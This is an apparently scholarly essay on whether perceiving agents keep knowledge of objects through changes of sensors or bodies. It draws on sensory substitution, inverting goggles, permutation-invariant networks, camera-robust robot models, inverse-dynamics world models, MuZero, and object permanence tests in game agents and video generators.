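Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that trained users of the vibrating chair perceive in a vision-like way because they have mastered laws that the device shares with sight. *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* (Briscoe, 2015) explains the same results differently. On Briscoe's account, a perceptual system infers the most probable cause of its input, and vibrations on the back are usually caused by something touching it. Moving the camera provides evidence against this cause, because aiming a camera doesn't normally change what is touching one's back. It also tells users where the camera is pointing, which they need to know to locate an object. Briscoe concludes that people who didn't control the camera could, in principle, also locate objects if they had reliable information about its position.

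The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A user who notices that the vibrations change as the camera moves has already learned a simple contingency, and Briscoe objects only to the claim that users need detailed knowledge of such contingencies.

He has better evidence against the claim that the experience resembles vision. In one experiment he cites, people trained for a week with a device that stimulates the tongue. Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex then made four blind participants feel tingling on their tongues, whereas sighted participants who had trained in blindfolds saw flashes of light.

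Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, compare using such a device to reading. Users learn a code for objects they already know through other senses, much as readers learn a code for words they already know from speech. Some of these codes are quite arbitrary, such as one that turns pictures into sound, with higher pitch for higher positions and greater loudness for brighter ones. Deroy and Auvray also note that the evidence for objects "out there" comes mostly from what users say, and that no device is nearly as fast or accurate as sight. Such reports may take a long time to appear. Bach-y-Rita's users had 20 to 40 hours of training, while people who wore *The Unfolding Space Glove*, a recent device that signals distance through the hand, gave no clear reports after two hours.

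Whether an agent has learned about objects doesn't depend on which sense its experience resembles. White and colleagues' experienced users had learned about objects, since they could describe how several were arranged on a table, even when some partly hid others. If the comparison with reading is right, they had much of that knowledge before they used the device, so they would have kept it through a change of sensors, as the test requires.

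### Living with goggles

Goggles that invert the image change how the picture moves when the wearer moves, but leave the objects unchanged. The psychologist George Stratton tried them on himself in the 1890s. At Innsbruck, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler later ran much longer experiments, and Kohler wore a pair day and night for 124 days. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical course. For the first three days, wearers held cups upside down to be filled and stepped over ceiling lamps. By the fifth day, objects began to look upright when the wearers traced their shapes by hand. From the sixth day, the wearers behaved normally and everything looked upright.

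There is little doubt that people wearing inverting goggles adapted their behaviour, since they went skiing and rode motorbikes. The claim that they came to see the world upright is much less secure. In a later experiment, four people wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days and learned to ride a bicycle, but none reported upright vision. They also still read faster when the text was physically upside down and the goggles turned it the right way up.

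The wearers still knew what cups and candles are, and they used this knowledge to interpret the new signals. Kohler reported that a candle that looked upside down began to look upright once somebody lit it, because flames go up, and that a cup did the same when somebody poured coffee into it. This is probably the clearest human case of object-related knowledge surviving a change in the apparatus.

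Adaptation was also piecemeal. After 18 days in reversing spectacles, one of Kohler's wearers saw cars on the correct side of the road but their number plates in mirror writing. Another researcher found that practice with one part of the body or one activity did little to improve the others. Kohler also tried spectacles that were blue on the left and yellow on the right. According to *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, the wearer's eye movements produced much weaker colour changes after ten days, but head movements with the eyes fixed still produced colour changes. If a single translation linked people's sensory signals to their knowledge of objects, correcting that translation should have corrected everything at once.

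Psychologists also disagree about whether wearers have to move themselves to adapt. Richard Held and Alan Hein had people look at their hand through prisms that shifted the image sideways. People adapted if they moved the hand themselves, but not if the experimenters moved it. But Briscoe cites later experiments in which people adapted when somebody else moved them, or even when they kept still, provided the conflict between the seen and felt position of the limb was obvious. Moving oneself seems to be an especially good source of information about the new arrangement, but not the only one.

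### A network that identifies its own inputs

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built an agent that does have a single translation stage. It can keep working while its inputs change places at random, which no goggle wearer has had to do. An ordinary network fails because each weight is tied to a fixed position in the input. If its third input was an angle during training and is now a speed, the network treats the speed as an angle.

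In Tang and Ha's agent, every input goes to its own copy of one small network. All the copies have the same weights, so nothing marks one in advance as the copy for angles. Each receives its own input and the agent's previous action, and produces two outputs. The key, k, works as a description of what kind of signal this seems to be, and the value, v, carries the reading itself. Leaving out some learned scaling, each part of the summary that goes to the rest of the agent is

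m = Σ σ(q · kᵢ) vᵢ

where q is a fixed query, σ turns the match between query and key into a weight, and the sum runs over all inputs i. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum, so shuffling the inputs leaves m unchanged.

The copies need the previous action because signals can look alike. In a walking robot, for example, most readings are joint angles and speeds that vary over similar ranges in similar ways. The way a reading responds to commands helps show which joint it comes from. The engineers in O'Regan and Noë's Titanic story used the same method on their scrambled control panel.

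In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole hinged to a cart, using five readings. An ordinary network averaged 593 points with the inputs in their usual order and 38 after a shuffle. Tang and Ha's agent averaged 472 and 471. It scores lower in the usual order because it has to spend the start of every episode identifying its inputs. When Tang and Ha added five channels of noise, it still scored 461. An ordinary network that had trained with every reading supplied twice fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced the duplicates. (Tang and Ha halved their layer's output by hand to allow for the extra channels, so their agent did not cope with them entirely by itself.)

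The result was similar for a simulated walking robot with 28 readings. Shuffling the readings reduced the ordinary network's score from 2,700 to 232, while Tang and Ha's agent scored 2,576 with shuffled readings. For two video games, Tang and Ha cut the screen into patches of six by six pixels and shuffled the patches. Their agent still scored a perfect 21 in *Pong*. In a driving game it scored about 800, compared with 901 for an ordinary agent that saw the screen intact.

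Tang and Ha then reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during each episode, without having trained the agent for this:

| Time between shuffles | Pole | Walking robot | *Pong* | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| no reshuffling | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The walking robot kept 80% of its score even when its inputs were shuffled every 25 steps. The pole agent needed much longer to recover, and the *Pong* agent's score fell from perfect to almost the worst possible.

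These results show that the agent can quickly re-identify its sensors, and so has mastered apparatus-related contingencies. It can do this partly because its designers built it so that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Philipona and colleagues, by contrast, proved that certain facts about space don't depend on how sensors encode them. The agent also can't cope with shuffled actions because, as Tang and Ha explain, it would need feedback, including rewards, to learn what each action now did.

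There is much less evidence of object-related knowledge. In the pole task, a linear probe on the summary recovered the cart's speed with an R² of 0.62 but its position with only 0.35. In *Pong*, each copy receives only the last four frames of its own patch and the previous action. Because the summary ignores the order of the patches, it is the same whether the ball is in the middle of one otherwise blank patch or another. The agent can't know which patch the ball is in unless a later stage tracks the ball over time, so a perfect score is poor evidence that it knows where the ball is.

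The driving game provides somewhat better evidence. When Tang and Ha replaced the grass around the road with four different pictures, their agent scored between 171 and 661, while the ordinary agent scored below zero every time. Their agent attended mainly to the edges of the road, so it had learned something about the road that did not depend on the grass. But only the scenery changed while the screen stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that knowledge of a particular road survives a change of sensors.

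### New cameras and new hands

Robots at work face milder changes, such as a moved camera or a new gripper. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Engineers make these models by taking networks trained on images and text from the internet and training them further on recordings of robots.

Moving the camera can be enough to make these agents fail. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks, in which changing the viewpoint cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%, even though the objects stayed the same. The models had apparently learned which movements go with which images, and much of what they had learned about the objects was of no use from a new angle.

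Newer designs lose far less performance without retraining. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), moving the cameras to unfamiliar positions reduced the average success rate of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, by 16 percentage points on one simulated benchmark. The paper's new model lost 0.81 points on the same benchmark, and its success rate on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 95.70% to 95.15%. Both models had four camera views, which probably makes the test easier than one with a single camera.

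How much performance a real robot loses when its camera view changes depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a method for training a robot to act consistently across camera views. From a camera position not used in training, the robot closed a laptop lid in 30 of 30 attempts but placed headphones on a stand in only 14 of 30. With ordinary training on mixed views, it placed the headphones in 5 of 30. The remaining failures came partly from thin objects and from views in which depth was hard to judge. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained a model with five real camera positions and tested it with moving and hand-held cameras. It failed mainly when an object was at the edge of the view, when the robot blocked its own camera or when the task was beyond the arm's reach. These failures are weak evidence about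 whether the robot's knowledge depends on one camera, because any agent would struggle with an object it could hardly see or reach.

Agents adapt less easily to a changed body. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) reports that existing models rarely work on a new robot without retraining, even if only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera is different. Its model learns to describe movements in ordinary language, such as "move left 5 cm", while a smaller attached network produces the robot's commands. The model succeeded in over 50% of attempts on robots it had never controlled, about twice the rate of the best earlier models. For other robots and more difficult tasks, it needed new data, but up to 2.5 times less than earlier models needed for the same results.

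"Move left 5 cm" describes the hand's motion in space, whatever motors the arm has. The same description can apply to a new robot, which may be why it transfers. But Zha and colleagues gave the model this common format and the hand's position in standard coordinates, so it didn't have to discover how an unfamiliar arm moves. The model also had knowledge of objects from the internet, which an agent that learned only from its own actions and observations would lack.

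The test robots may also have been too similar. *Cloak* (2026) points out that the grippers in these experiments all had two parallel jaws of the same colour, and argues that the gripper's appearance is the decisive obstacle to transfer. When *Cloak* masked the gripper in the model's visual input, a model trained with one gripper could work with others without new data. If masking helps this much, the unmasked models had probably not separated the appearance of the robot's body from what they had learned about the task.

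A robot that succeeds with a new camera or gripper may just be locating each object again in the new image. A stricter test would have the robot find a cup with one camera, then cover the cup, switch to another camera and ask the robot to reach for it. If it reached for the right place, it would have carried its knowledge of that cup from one sensor to another.

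## A world model trained to recover its own actions

Masking the gripper helped robots because it removed a part of the image that they had come to rely on. Researchers can also influence what a network takes from an image by changing what they train it to predict. Petr Ivashkov, Randall Balestriero and Bernhard Schölkopf do this in *Sensorimotor World Models*, which cites O'Regan and Noë's theory among its motivations. They train a network to identify which action came between two successive images. The network can only do this if it records some of what the actions change, and nothing requires it to record anything else. The model is therefore a good case for testing whether an agent represents things it can't control.

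### Collapse, and how recovering actions prevents it

Like the block-pushing model that Wang and colleagues studied, this one has an encoder, f, and a predictor, the forward model g. If o and o′ are successive images and a is the action between them, the encoder produces z = f(o) and z′ = f(o′). The forward loss, averaged over all the recorded transitions, is

L_fwd = |g(z, a) − z′|²

As in Wang and colleagues' model, the encoder could make this loss zero by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a small model on the forward loss alone, the encoder mapped all their test images to practically the same point.

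Their remedy is an inverse dynamics model h, which estimates the action from the two vectors. Its loss is

L_inv = |h(z, z′) − a|²

and training reduces the two losses together:

L = L_fwd + λ L_inv

where λ sets the weight of the second.

Suppose an agent on a line moves one step left (−1) or right (+1), equally often. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, h gets the same input every time, and its best prediction is the average action, 0. The squared error is then always 1, so the total loss is λ. If the encoder outputs the agent's position, the difference z′ − z is the action, and h makes no errors. The forward model also makes no errors, because it can add the action to the position. The total loss is then 0, so collapse is no longer the best solution.

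This argument shows that the best solution isn't collapsed, but training can still fail to find it. Ivashkov and colleagues had to choose λ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, and the best value for one task reduced planning performance on another almost to chance. Other ways to prevent collapse include freezing a pretrained encoder and taking targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, as the large video model V-JEPA 2 does. But these methods don't favour what the agent can control, as using actions is meant to do.

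### Dots and a triangle

Ivashkov and colleagues first trained the model on 64-pixel-wide pictures of coloured dots, in which each action shifts a dot by up to 16 pixels along each axis. The encoder turns each picture into a vector of 64 numbers. With a single dot, almost all the variation among these vectors lay along two directions. When they placed the dot at each point of a regular grid, the vectors formed a nearly square grid too.

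They then changed what the agent could move. When it moved two dots separately, the vectors had four significant dimensions. When the two dots always moved together, the vectors had two. The vectors also had two when the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, so the encoder had dropped the random dot. In the last world, the agent moved two dots separately and another two together, while a fifth moved at random. The vectors had six significant dimensions, as many as the agent could control.

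The two losses explain why the random dot disappears. Suppose the encoder recorded the dot's position along one axis, multiplied by some scale s. If the dot's steps along that axis average zero and have variance v, the forward model's best prediction is that the dot will stay where it is, which adds s²v to the forward loss. Recording the position doesn't lower the inverse loss, because the dot's steps are unrelated to the action. The total loss is therefore lowest when s is zero.

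That explanation depends on the dot being unpredictable. A dot that never moved would add nothing to the forward loss, so the objective would not favor either recording it or leaving it out. The distance between the two dots that moved together may be a similar case. Ivashkov and colleagues appear to have sampled the two starting positions separately. If so, the distance varied between examples but stayed constant during each transition, and the encoder could have recorded it without increasing the forward loss, but didn't.

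The effect is visible in an experiment with an asymmetric triangle, which moves around the picture and turns in the same way in all three conditions. Only the actions reported to the model differ. After training, Ivashkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the picture from the vector. When the actions included both shifts and turns, the decoder drew a sharp, correctly oriented triangle. When they included only shifts and the triangle turned at random, it drew a round blur in the right place. Without any actions there was no inverse loss, so the encoder collapsed and the decoder drew the same average smudge every time. The pictures contained the same information in all three conditions, so the blur came from the limited actions reported to the model. This result fits von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, which the paper cites.

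What the encoder keeps, it arranges well. In the single-dot world, the forward model learned something close to

g(z, a) ≈ z + ρ(a)

where ρ(a) is a fixed shift for each action. An action thus has the same effect on the vector wherever the dot is, and the predictions stayed close to the true vectors over five steps in a row. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz got evenly spaced codes by moving the room between transitions. Here the inverse loss probably helps, because h can read off the action most easily if each action always shifts the vector by the same amount.

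### Cubes and blocks

The same approach works on harder tasks, but its advantage over other methods is less clear. Ivashkov and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: going through a doorway (TwoRoom), moving a two-jointed arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and moving a cube with a robot gripper (OGBench-Cube). Like Wang and colleagues' model, theirs plans towards a picture of the goal. The main comparison was with a model that has the same encoder and predictor but replaces the inverse loss with the regulariser from *LeWorldModel*, which pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The two models did about equally well on three tasks, but on the cube task the inverse-dynamics model succeeded in 84% of attempts and the Gaussian one in 59%.

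There are two reasons to give this gap little weight. Ivashkov and colleagues let the rival's predictor use only one past image, whereas the original used three on this task. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) reports that the original's published score is 74%. In the same published figures, the original is ahead on Push-T (96% against 83%) and Reacher (86% against 66%).

Byrd and colleagues also found that the cube task hardly requires the agent to see. Success rates didn't change when they covered the scene or pointed the camera away from the robot. The actions in this task move the gripper directly through space, so the planner only needs to encode the goal picture properly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model follows what is happening in front of it.

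The probes say more. These are the R² scores for reading each quantity from the frozen vectors:

| Quantity | Linear probe, inverse-dynamics model | Linear probe, Gaussian model | Non-linear probe, inverse-dynamics model | Non-linear probe, Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: agent position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Push-T: block position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Push-T: block orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.987 |
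| Cube: gripper position | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The inverse-dynamics model encodes the agent, the gripper and the cube almost perfectly, but the block's orientation much less well. This is probably because the agent's own position before and after a step is usually enough to recover the action, so the encoder doesn't need information about the block, even though the agent can control the block by pushing it. The inverse loss therefore seems to train the encoder to represent an action's direct effects better than its indirect ones. Most robots are built to move other objects, so this weakness is more serious than failing to encode a dot that no action can move.

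The encoder also has no memory. It turns one image into one vector, and the forward model predicts from that vector and the next action alone. The vector can't record speed, which a single image doesn't show. It also loses an object as soon as something else covers it, so the model can't pass the test of keeping track of what is out of view. Any two histories that end in the same image produce the same vector. If a door looks the same locked and unlocked, the model can't distinguish the two states, even if an earlier image showed the key turning. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest giving the encoder a short history of images, which would help with speed but not with an object that stays hidden for long.

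### A regulariser that doesn't mention actions

The Gaussian regulariser doesn't favour information about what the agent controls. It projects the encoder's vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along them don't follow a bell curve. Giving every image the same vector incurs a large penalty because the values have no spread. The encoder has to fill all 192 dimensions with information from the images, but the regulariser doesn't determine which information it uses.

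As a result, the vector tends to retain more of the scene. In *LeWorldModel*, a decoder trained alongside the model could redraw the picture from the vector, although redrawing was not part of the model's own training. The predictions also depend on where objects are. When an object suddenly jumped to a random place, the gap between the predicted and actual vectors rose sharply. When an object changed colour, the gap rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

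*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies LeJEPA, the method the regulariser comes from, and proves that its vectors recover the world's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, if and only if those variables are Gaussian. The positions of an agent that moves between two rooms are not Gaussian, which may explain why *LeWorldModel* did worse than its rivals on TwoRoom. *LeWorldModel* instead attributes the result to the task varying in too few ways to fill so many dimensions.

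Objects that the agent doesn't control can make the Gaussian model fail almost completely. Byrd and colleagues trained the models on pictures with two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges and never covered the task. The Gaussian model's success rate on Push-T fell to 1%, while the inverse-dynamics model still succeeded in 86% of attempts. On TwoRoom the figures were 33% and 98%. The regulariser doesn't distinguish useful from useless variation, so the Gaussian model may have encoded the rectangles instead of the agent. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a latent world model's predictions for different actions become indistinguishable while its training loss keeps improving.

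The inverse loss also has limits. With the two rectangles present, the inverse-dynamics model collapsed on Reacher and succeeded in only 10% of attempts, perhaps because the arm is thin and fills little of the picture. With 64 rectangles, its success rate on Push-T fell to 27%, and results varied greatly between training runs. In theory, the best solution is to ignore uncontrolled objects, but training reaches it less reliably as the number of those objects grows.

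### MuZero keeps what matters for winning

A model can also learn from reward, and then it has a reason to keep some things it can't control. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learned these games without being given the rules and plays the board games at a superhuman level. It encodes the recent observations as a hidden state, updates that state for each imagined move, and predicts three things from it: the immediate reward r, the value v (how much reward to expect in the long run) and the policy p (which move to choose). Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, its loss is

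L = Σ [ℓ_r(u, r) + ℓ_v(z, v) + ℓ_p(π, p)]

where u is the reward the agent received, z is here the value it should have predicted, and π is the policy that a search through possible moves recommended. The sum runs over the present and five imagined steps. No term compares the hidden state with a picture or with the true state of the game. Dreamer, by contrast, also learns to reconstruct its images.

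In principle, MuZero's model should represent a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man*, because it can end the game, and leave out a decoration that affects nothing. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes part of this precise. It calls a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong, and shows that reducing a version of MuZero's loss also reduces the model's error in this sense for the policy that collected the data.

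In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. For Go on a small board, the decoder placed the stones accurately. For *Ms. Pac-Man* it blurred the ghosts, and for *Breakout* it often left out the ball. The reconstructions got worse as the model predicted further ahead, much faster in the Atari games than in the board games.

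These drawings could overstate or understate what an ordinary MuZero represents. The decoder's errors also shaped the hidden state during training, so the state may contain more of the picture than an ordinary MuZero's would. But a ball covers so few pixels that a decoder can leave it out with little increase in error. The *Breakout* agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without any information about the ball. Drawing the game well also doesn't seem to matter much for playing it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model more faithful but left its performance much the same.

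The model's reward predictions are a better guide to what it has learned. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared them with the true outcomes in *Breakout* and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The errors grew the further ahead the model predicted, and they were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. A search that used the model without the agent's learned preferences to guide it worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely for the other two tasks.

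MuZero therefore does poorly on the test of using its knowledge in new tasks, at least in these three environments. A model that had learned how a spacecraft moves should predict the result of a foolish manoeuvre as accurately as that of a sensible one, but MuZero's model is accurate mostly for actions close to those the agent already takes. Go may be an exception, since Schrittwieser and colleagues found that searching for much longer with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, though that search used the learned preferences.

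### Should a world model keep what the agent can't control?

Ivashkov and colleagues concede that their model may discard information that a later task needs, and they call this "a feature rather than a bug". They think perception exists for action, so a good representation keeps the distinctions that matter for what the agent can do. The result with the rectangles gives this view some support, since the model that didn't favour controllable things could no longer plan.

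But something the agent can't control may still matter to it, as a pedestrian stepping into the road matters to a driver. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this case in a small environment. In one corner of a 12-by-12-pixel picture, a patch switches on or off at random, whatever the agent does, and the agent gets a reward if its action matches the patch. An encoder trained with inverse dynamics on random actions lost the patch's state. A linear probe of its representation was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes were right 100% of the time for an encoder trained to reconstruct the picture and for one trained to predict reward.

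The experiment is an extreme case, because the patch is as unpredictable as a coin toss and few important things in the world are. The problem is also easy to fix. The encoder still recorded the patch perfectly when only 5% of the transitions came with a reward. Inverse dynamics alone also worked if the recorded agent already responded to the patch, because the patch then helped to reveal the action. Similarly, an encoder trained on recordings of a careful driver would keep traffic lights, because their colour helps explain the braking. Ivashkov and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, because it can let in things the agent doesn't control, but it is an advantage for anyone who wants a model of the world.

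A compromise is to keep whatever affects the things the agent controls. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) divides the world into a part s and a remainder e that develop independently:

P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

and looks for the smallest s that makes this true. The agent may have no control over some of what s contains. A car that could hit the agent belongs in s because it affects where the agent will be. The colour of a block that the agent pushes does not.

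Recovering single actions isn't enough to find this s. *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) notes that one-step inverse models ignore irrelevant noise but can miss part of the state that matters. Suppose an agent is three steps from a door that somebody else opens and closes. Two successive pictures reveal the agent's step whether or not they show the door. But recording the door helps if the network has to recover the first step of a longer journey from pictures of its start and end. An agent that ended up in the next room probably set off towards the door if it was open, and towards a longer way round if it was shut. The proofs that such multi-step methods work assume a finite number of states, so they don't cover a robot arm or a moving camera.

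Byrd and colleagues instead divide the vector. Their encoder uses 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. The model predicts the 64 numbers without using the actions, and plans with only the other 128. With the two rectangles in the picture, it succeeded on Reacher in 48% of attempts, compared with 10% for the undivided inverse-dynamics model. The 64 numbers could record things the agent doesn't control without affecting its plans. But Byrd and colleagues redrew only pictures without rectangles, so they didn't show that these numbers tracked the rectangles. They also assume that what the agent controls never interacts with the rest of the world, which they note rules out a person working beside the robot.

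The sensorimotor theory allows an agent to learn about things it can't move, since walking round a cube changes how the cube looks. In the experiments by Ivashkov and colleagues, the camera is fixed, so an action can change the image only by moving something in the scene. If the camera moved with the agent, walls and furniture would shift across the image at every step, and an encoder could use them to recover the agent's movements. The same inverse loss might then lead the encoder to record many things the agent can't move.

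## Hidden objects in game agents and interactive video generators

Ivashkov and colleagues' encoder works from one image at a time, so it loses an object as soon as something covers it. A model with a memory could do better. But on O'Regan and Noë's theory, a perceiver that can look again doesn't need to store much. To test whether an agent keeps track of unseen objects, experimenters therefore have to prevent it from looking again.

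An agent that fails such a test may have represented the object and then forgotten it, or may never have represented it. Its latent state may also still represent the object, but with no effect on what the agent does. A longer memory would help only if the agent forgot the object, so it is worth finding out which happened.

### Rewards in cups, in holes and behind walls

Animal-AI is a simulated arena where artificial agents can take tests designed for animals and infants. The agent is a ball that collects green and yellow rewards and avoids red zones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes an accompanying library with over 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone, most of them from a battery called O-PIAAGETS.

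*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used part of this battery to compare 30 children aged four to seven with agents trained by two algorithms. One was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns how to act without learning a model of the world. It adjusts the agent's behaviour in small steps, making actions that led to reward more likely. Whether the agent has a memory depends on the network that PPO trains.

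The other was the third version of Dreamer, which has a memory built into its world model. At each step it computes

h′ = f(h, z, a)

where h is the memory, z is a compressed description of the current image, a is the action and h′ is the updated memory. Dreamer predicts the next description from h′ and then corrects it when the next image arrives. It also learns to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward. To improve its behaviour, it runs the model forward without any images, relying on its own predictions, and learns which actions lead to reward in these imagined sequences.

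While a wall hides a reward, only h can carry information about it. If h loses that information, the imagined sequences won't contain the reward, and Dreamer has no reason to go behind the wall. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer learns mainly from reconstructing images and less from predicting reward and value. This may be a handicap with hidden objects, since a small ball that is out of view for most of an episode makes little difference to the reconstructions.

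The agents and children faced three kinds of task. In the cup task, a reward falls into one of three walled enclosures, and the player has to pick a ramp. The ramps lead in but not out, so the choice is final. In the grid task, the player watches from the top of a large ramp as a reward drops into one of four, eight or twelve deep holes. In the rolling task, which is based on experiments with chicks, a reward rolls to one side of the arena and disappears behind a wall while the player cannot move. Each task has control versions with the same layout, in which the reward stays visible because the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are shallow.

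The combination of tasks is meant to rule out shortcuts. A player could solve the cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the reward and searching from there. But in some rolling tasks, the lights go out while the reward is midway between the two sides, and the reward is out of sight when they come back on. The player then has to work out where the reward went from the direction it was rolling, or from which wall is large enough to hide it. Going behind the largest wall would solve many of the rolling tasks, but the cups have walls of equal width and the grid has no walls. An agent could still learn both shortcuts and use each where it works.

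Voudouris and colleagues trained five agents with each algorithm, giving each a different mixture of tasks. For comparison, they also tested agents that moved at random and a rule-based agent that approaches any reward it sees and steers round obstacles, but remembers nothing. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

| Player | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Rolling, visible | Rolling, hidden |
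|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Rule-based agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer, trained on all the controls | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer, trained on some controls and some hidden tasks | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO, trained on all the controls | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The contrast is clearest in the grid task. The Dreamer agent trained on all the controls did as well as the children when it could see the reward, but passed only 6% of the tasks when it couldn't. Jumping into a random hole would succeed 8% of the time even on the largest grid, so this agent probably often failed to enter any hole. The rule-based agent's score also fell, from 58% to 4%. Dreamer may have learned only to approach rewards it could see.

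The other tasks are less informative. Dreamer could hardly solve the cup task even when the reward was visible, so its failure with hidden rewards is weak evidence about object permanence. In the rolling task, the rule-based agent found almost half of the hidden rewards without memory, presumably because it could walk round the walls and look. Dreamer's results of 21% and 25% are therefore not evidence that it kept track of the reward.

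Part of the gap may also come from unfamiliarity, because the Dreamer agent with the best grid score had practised the visible versions but never the hidden ones. Practice with hidden rewards didn't raise the score of the other agent in the table, but that agent was also much worse at the visible versions. A fifth Dreamer agent had the longest training and the widest mixture of tasks, but something had evidently gone wrong with its training, because it passed only 10% of the basic tasks, compared with 34% for random movement.

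Voudouris and colleagues conclude that, with the settings and training they used, only the children showed robust object permanence. They measured the agents' behavior but not the contents of their latent states, so the results can't separate forgetting from the other explanations. A probe for the reward's position could help separate them. If the probe worked while the reward was visible and got steadily worse after it was hidden, Dreamer would be forgetting. If the probe kept working while the agent went elsewhere, Dreamer would be failing to use information it still had.

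Stronger agents have appeared since. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* after learning only from recorded play. It replaces the single memory h with a transformer that can directly access 192 frames, about ten seconds of play. Obtaining diamonds takes a long series of steps, but it doesn't test memory for hidden objects, because a player can look around again at any time. No published work seems to test Dreamer 4 on tasks like the cups and holes, so the 2024 scores are best read as results for an older generation of agents.

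### How a video generator remembers

An interactive video generator replaces the game rather than the player. The user presses keys, and the generator predicts each new stretch of video from the earlier frames and the user's actions. This makes it a world model in the usual sense, but it has no game engine that stores where everything is. When the user turns away from a tree, the only record of the tree is what the generator has kept from earlier frames. The generator can't look up the tree's location in the world, because it has to generate whatever the user sees on turning back.

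Early interactive video generators lost track of off-screen parts of a scene almost at once. Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, a generated imitation of *Minecraft*, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made the model create an entirely new world. Those views contain nothing that identifies the place. About a month after Oasis appeared, Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2, which could redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute.

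Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that *Genie 3* stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back about one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames a second. They call this consistency emergent because the model has no explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, the latest version of Genie, on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, more realistic physics and more natural movement, but it hasn't solved the problem of hidden objects. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists drift in visual details and object permanence among the model's limitations. The drift becomes more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex changes to the prompt, or when the user moves around a scene. The page gives no figures for the drift, and the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction.

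Many generators forget because they keep only a short window of recent frames to save memory and time. Keeping more frames doesn't always help. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) explains how a generator can still store a frame but no longer be able to retrieve it.

The generator looks up stored frames by comparing a description of what it is drawing with a description of each frame. These descriptions are lists of numbers, and the model marks each frame's time by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with time. One pair's contribution to the match has the form

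A cos(θδ + φ)

where A and φ depend on the contents being compared, θ is the pair's speed of rotation and δ is the frame's age. Suppose that φ is zero, θ is 10° per step, and the model never met frames older than five steps in training. It has then seen angles only up to 50°, for which the cosine stays above 0.6. For a frame 18 steps old the angle is 180° and the cosine is −1, so a good match in content now counts against the frame. Real models have many pairs rotating at different speeds. The fast ones go all the way round during training and meet no new angles later, so the effect is usually partial.

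Rotation also interferes with averaging old frames together, a common way to save space. If two frames have similar contents but their angles differ by 180°, their average is close to zero. Wu and colleagues' method, WorldTrace, undoes the rotation before storing a frame and later assigns the frame an artificial age within the range the model was trained on. It keeps some distinctive frames intact, averages others, and requires no retraining.

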